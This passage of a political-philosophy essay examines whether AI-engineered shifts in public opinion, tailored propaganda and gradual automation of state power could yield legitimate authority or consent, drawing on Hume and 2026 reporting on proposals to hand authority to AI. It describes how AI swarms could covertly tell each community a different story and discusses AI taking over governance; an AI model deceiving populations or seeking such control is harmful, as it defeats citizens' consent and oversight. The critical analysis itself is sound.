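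Exposing the lie afterwards may change nothing. A subject who learns about the invented accounts still sees ninety-nine real people obeying the new government, and she still loses by resisting alone. So we cannot judge an engineered shift just by asking whether people would keep complying if they knew where their expectations had come from, because these subjects would. The usurper's guards would also keep complying, unless learning the truth about one another led them to expect a mutiny.

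A better test is whether people who knew the whole story would keep the new arrangement if they could all change together. People in the country that hated its regime would keep the new arrangement, while people in the contented country would go back to the old one. This is still only hypothetical consent, which Dworkin thought was no contract at all, but telling people the truth and holding a vote can turn it into actual consent.

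Without such a vote, the organiser cannot cite people's obedience as consent, because she removed their alternative. Obeying the old regime was safe until her lie made everyone else abandon it.

### Whether time would cure it

Hume thinks long possession can turn a usurper's family into lawful rulers. Part of his case also applies to an engineered shift. After eighty years, almost everyone the organiser deceived will be dead. Their grandchildren will have bought houses, signed contracts and raised families under the new laws, and a second upheaval would hurt people who have done nothing wrong. This gives the grandchildren a good reason to obey, and it applies whether the organiser used AI or radio.

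People's silence can't count for much unless they know enough to object. Hume compares political titles with titles to land, and land law has a similar requirement. In England and the United States, someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner, but only if they occupy it openly, so that the owner has a chance to object.

The subjects in Hume's account of conquest usually know that nobody asked for their consent. The Romans knew that Augustus had established his authority by violence, yet Hume says they were extremely grateful to him. People who do not know that anyone engineered a shift have never had the chance to decide whether to forgive it. And if the invented subjects are still posting messages fifty years later, the fraud is still going on.

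Even open possession of power does not always win acceptance. Hume notes that the house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, yet supporters of the rival house of York seemed to multiply daily.

### How far this differs from older propaganda

Rulers hid the authorship of their propaganda long before AI. Kunst and colleagues mention China's "50 cent party", whose members paraphrase messages from a central source. Older large-scale campaigns had to reuse the same templates, which made them easier to detect. AI makes the same kind of deception harder to detect because it can word every message differently.

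A more important difference seems to be that AI can privately tell each group something different. Everyone who heard the colonel's broadcast knew what the others had heard, so an officer who knew that the army was divided could have contradicted him in public. Schroeder and colleagues describe how AI agents could give each community its own misleading version of events. The organiser might tell farmers that her government will raise the price of bread, and tell townspeople that it will lower it. Politicians have long made contradictory promises on doorsteps, but they needed canvassers, who could discover the contradiction by talking to each other.

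Tailoring is more useful to a ruler who wants to prevent a revolt than to an organiser who wants to start one. The ruler only needs each subject to think that they are nearly alone in wanting a revolt, which doesn't require common knowledge.

AI may also make the shift faster. Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm might run millions of small tests of its messages and spread the most successful ones at machine speed. But quick shifts are not new, since the colonel needed only two days. Speed matters mainly because people have to act on a claim before they can check it, and Hume's usurper already understood this when he gave his enemies no time to assemble.

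Another worry is that a few companies control the most capable systems. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), private firms are making decisions of "genuine constitutional consequence" behind closed doors. Absolute monarchs also made such decisions in private, but their subjects knew who the monarch was. If a company changed what its chatbot told people about their neighbours, it might alter their expectations without their knowing that anyone had made a decision.

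The article also predicts that today's users' grandchildren will live inside the systems that these firms build. Whether an engineered shift would last that long depends on why people obey. If they obey only because false messages keep arriving, their obedience will end when someone shuts down the system. But if they have begun to obey because they see others obeying, they will keep obeying after it is shut down, and the shift will be about as hard to reverse as any other convention.

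### Rulers who need fewer people

A shift engineered with AI might be harder to reverse than any earlier one if rulers no longer needed people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people fairly well largely because they depended on them for work, taxes and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. If AI replaces them, the state can neglect its citizens with less risk to itself. The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not rely on taxpayers.

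Hume's tyrants depended at least on the opinion of their soldiers. The usurper used to be safe because his hundred guards did not know one another's intentions. If he replaces forty-one of them with machines that obey only him, and deposing him still takes sixty guards, the other fifty-nine could meet openly, discover that they all hate him, and still be too few.

The shopkeeper's tax could change in a similar way. General refusal to pay is an equilibrium only because the tax office cannot catch many evaders at once. If AI let it catch half of all evaders, however many there were, evasion would always cost more on average than the tax, and general refusal would no longer be an equilibrium. She would pay whether or not she expected her neighbours to, and her payment would be even weaker evidence of what she accepts than it is now.

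This matters for the deflationary argument because people under most past governments, though they had never consented, could bring the government down if enough of them stopped obeying. That power was hard to use, as the guards' position shows, but even a tyrant had to fear it. A ruler who removed it with AI would take away a power that people had kept despite conquest and fraud.

The power might not disappear. Somebody has to build, repair and instruct the machines, and a technician who could switch them off would matter more than any guard. Hume's check would then depend on the opinions of a few engineers. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to spread through the administration and the courts as well. They add the condition that rulers succeed in controlling their AI systems, and rulers may not succeed.

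Their forecast is also open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If AI put most workers out of a job and deprived the state of tax revenue, the resulting crisis might also stop people from building more AI. Their argument is best read as a warning about what could happen if progress continued.

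### Relying on AI and consenting to it

People might also hand over power without anyone deceiving them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how expecting automation can lead to this. If students expect AI to do the bookkeeping in ten years, fewer will train as bookkeepers, and firms will have to use AI because they cannot find human bookkeepers.

Dean Ball, an executive at the AI company OpenAI, thinks much of his industry has a similar expectation about government. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he described a "silent consensus" that AI will take over running companies and states. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). Ball rejects the view, and he published the lecture in November as a statement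 of his own opinions (Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*).

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligent AI to rule humanity. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option. His attitude is resignation rather than consent, and it may help bring about what he expects if each person keeps building such systems because she thinks others will build them anyway.

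A public dispute about this broke out in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives depend on the decision. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

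Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it do a particular task. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, gives his examples of such tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

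Amodei's distinction fits what people normally consent to. Someone who takes a driverless taxi to the station consents to a machine driving her there. She knows what she has agreed to, and she could have taken the bus. Even a million such rides do not give the taxi company a right to decide where the roads go.

Making good decisions also does not establish a right to rule. An AI system that decides well gains no more right to command people than a skilled accountant has to command a client. Raz's exception for matters that people should decide for themselves is close to what Amodei said about staying in charge.

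Cases are harder when nobody chose the system that decides. Suppose the shopkeeper gets an AI assistant because her suppliers accept orders only from one. The tax office then uses AI to decide whose accounts to inspect, and the court uses it to decide appeals. She now relies on AI because everyone she deals with does. She could give up her own assistant, though she would lose her business, but she cannot give up the tax office's. Nobody has asked her whether she accepts these decisions or given her a date by which to object, so her reliance fails Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, just as her residence did.

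Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think that such cases will become common. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that do not, and states may face similar pressure from rivals. Politicians might still pass the laws but increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Amodei's distinction is sound, but people could cross the line he draws without deciding to, because each of these tasks is of the kind he would consider delegating, yet together they come close to governing.

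Elected officials can still authorise a particular use of AI, much as they authorise a tax. If a town council votes to let an AI system run the traffic lights, residents who dislike the result can elect a council that will switch it off. This leaves them as much control over the lights as they have over a tax, though it is not consent by each resident. Residents would lose that control if nobody in the town knew how to run the lights without AI by the time they voted.
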